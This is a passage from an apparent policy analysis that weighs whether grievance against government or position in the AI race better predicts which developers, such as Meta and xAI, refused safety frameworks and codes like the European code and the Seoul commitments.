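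Of the three traits, grievance is the worst at separating the two groups, because nearly every company had one. Anthropic had the most serious grievance against the government of any company in the table, and it led the call for more rules. Position separates the groups best, with xAI as the only exception. But a match this good would happen by chance one time in five, and testing three traits makes it more likely that one will look like a good fit. The result also depends heavily on xAI's true attitude. If the reports about Musk are right and xAI belongs with the refusers, position would separate the groups perfectly, which would happen by chance 5 percent of the time.

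Without Nvidia, which is mainly a supplier, Meta is the only developer that refused. Position is still the best predictor, at 40 percent, but any trait unique to Meta, such as having Zuckerberg as chief executive, would predict refusal perfectly.

Among earlier agreements, Meta refused the European code, xAI refused two of its three chapters, and Mistral signed all of it. All three were behind the leaders, Mistral by the most. The Seoul signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral, IBM and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Most of the missing companies weren't training models close to the frontier, which may be why they never got round to writing a framework. The Chinese companies had by then made separate safety promises at home, so their absence doesn't mean they had rejected safety commitments altogether.

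These cases also aren't independent, since Meta and xAI appear in all of them. A developer's position in the race predicts refusal slightly better than its grievances do. A possible reason, based on the race models, is that a developer that is behind has more to gain by racing while others hold back. But the models also predict that such a developer would give up more to keep a leader from pulling away, and some pacing rules would hold the leader back. A company's answer may therefore depend more on whether the particular rule would close or preserve the gap than on its position in general.
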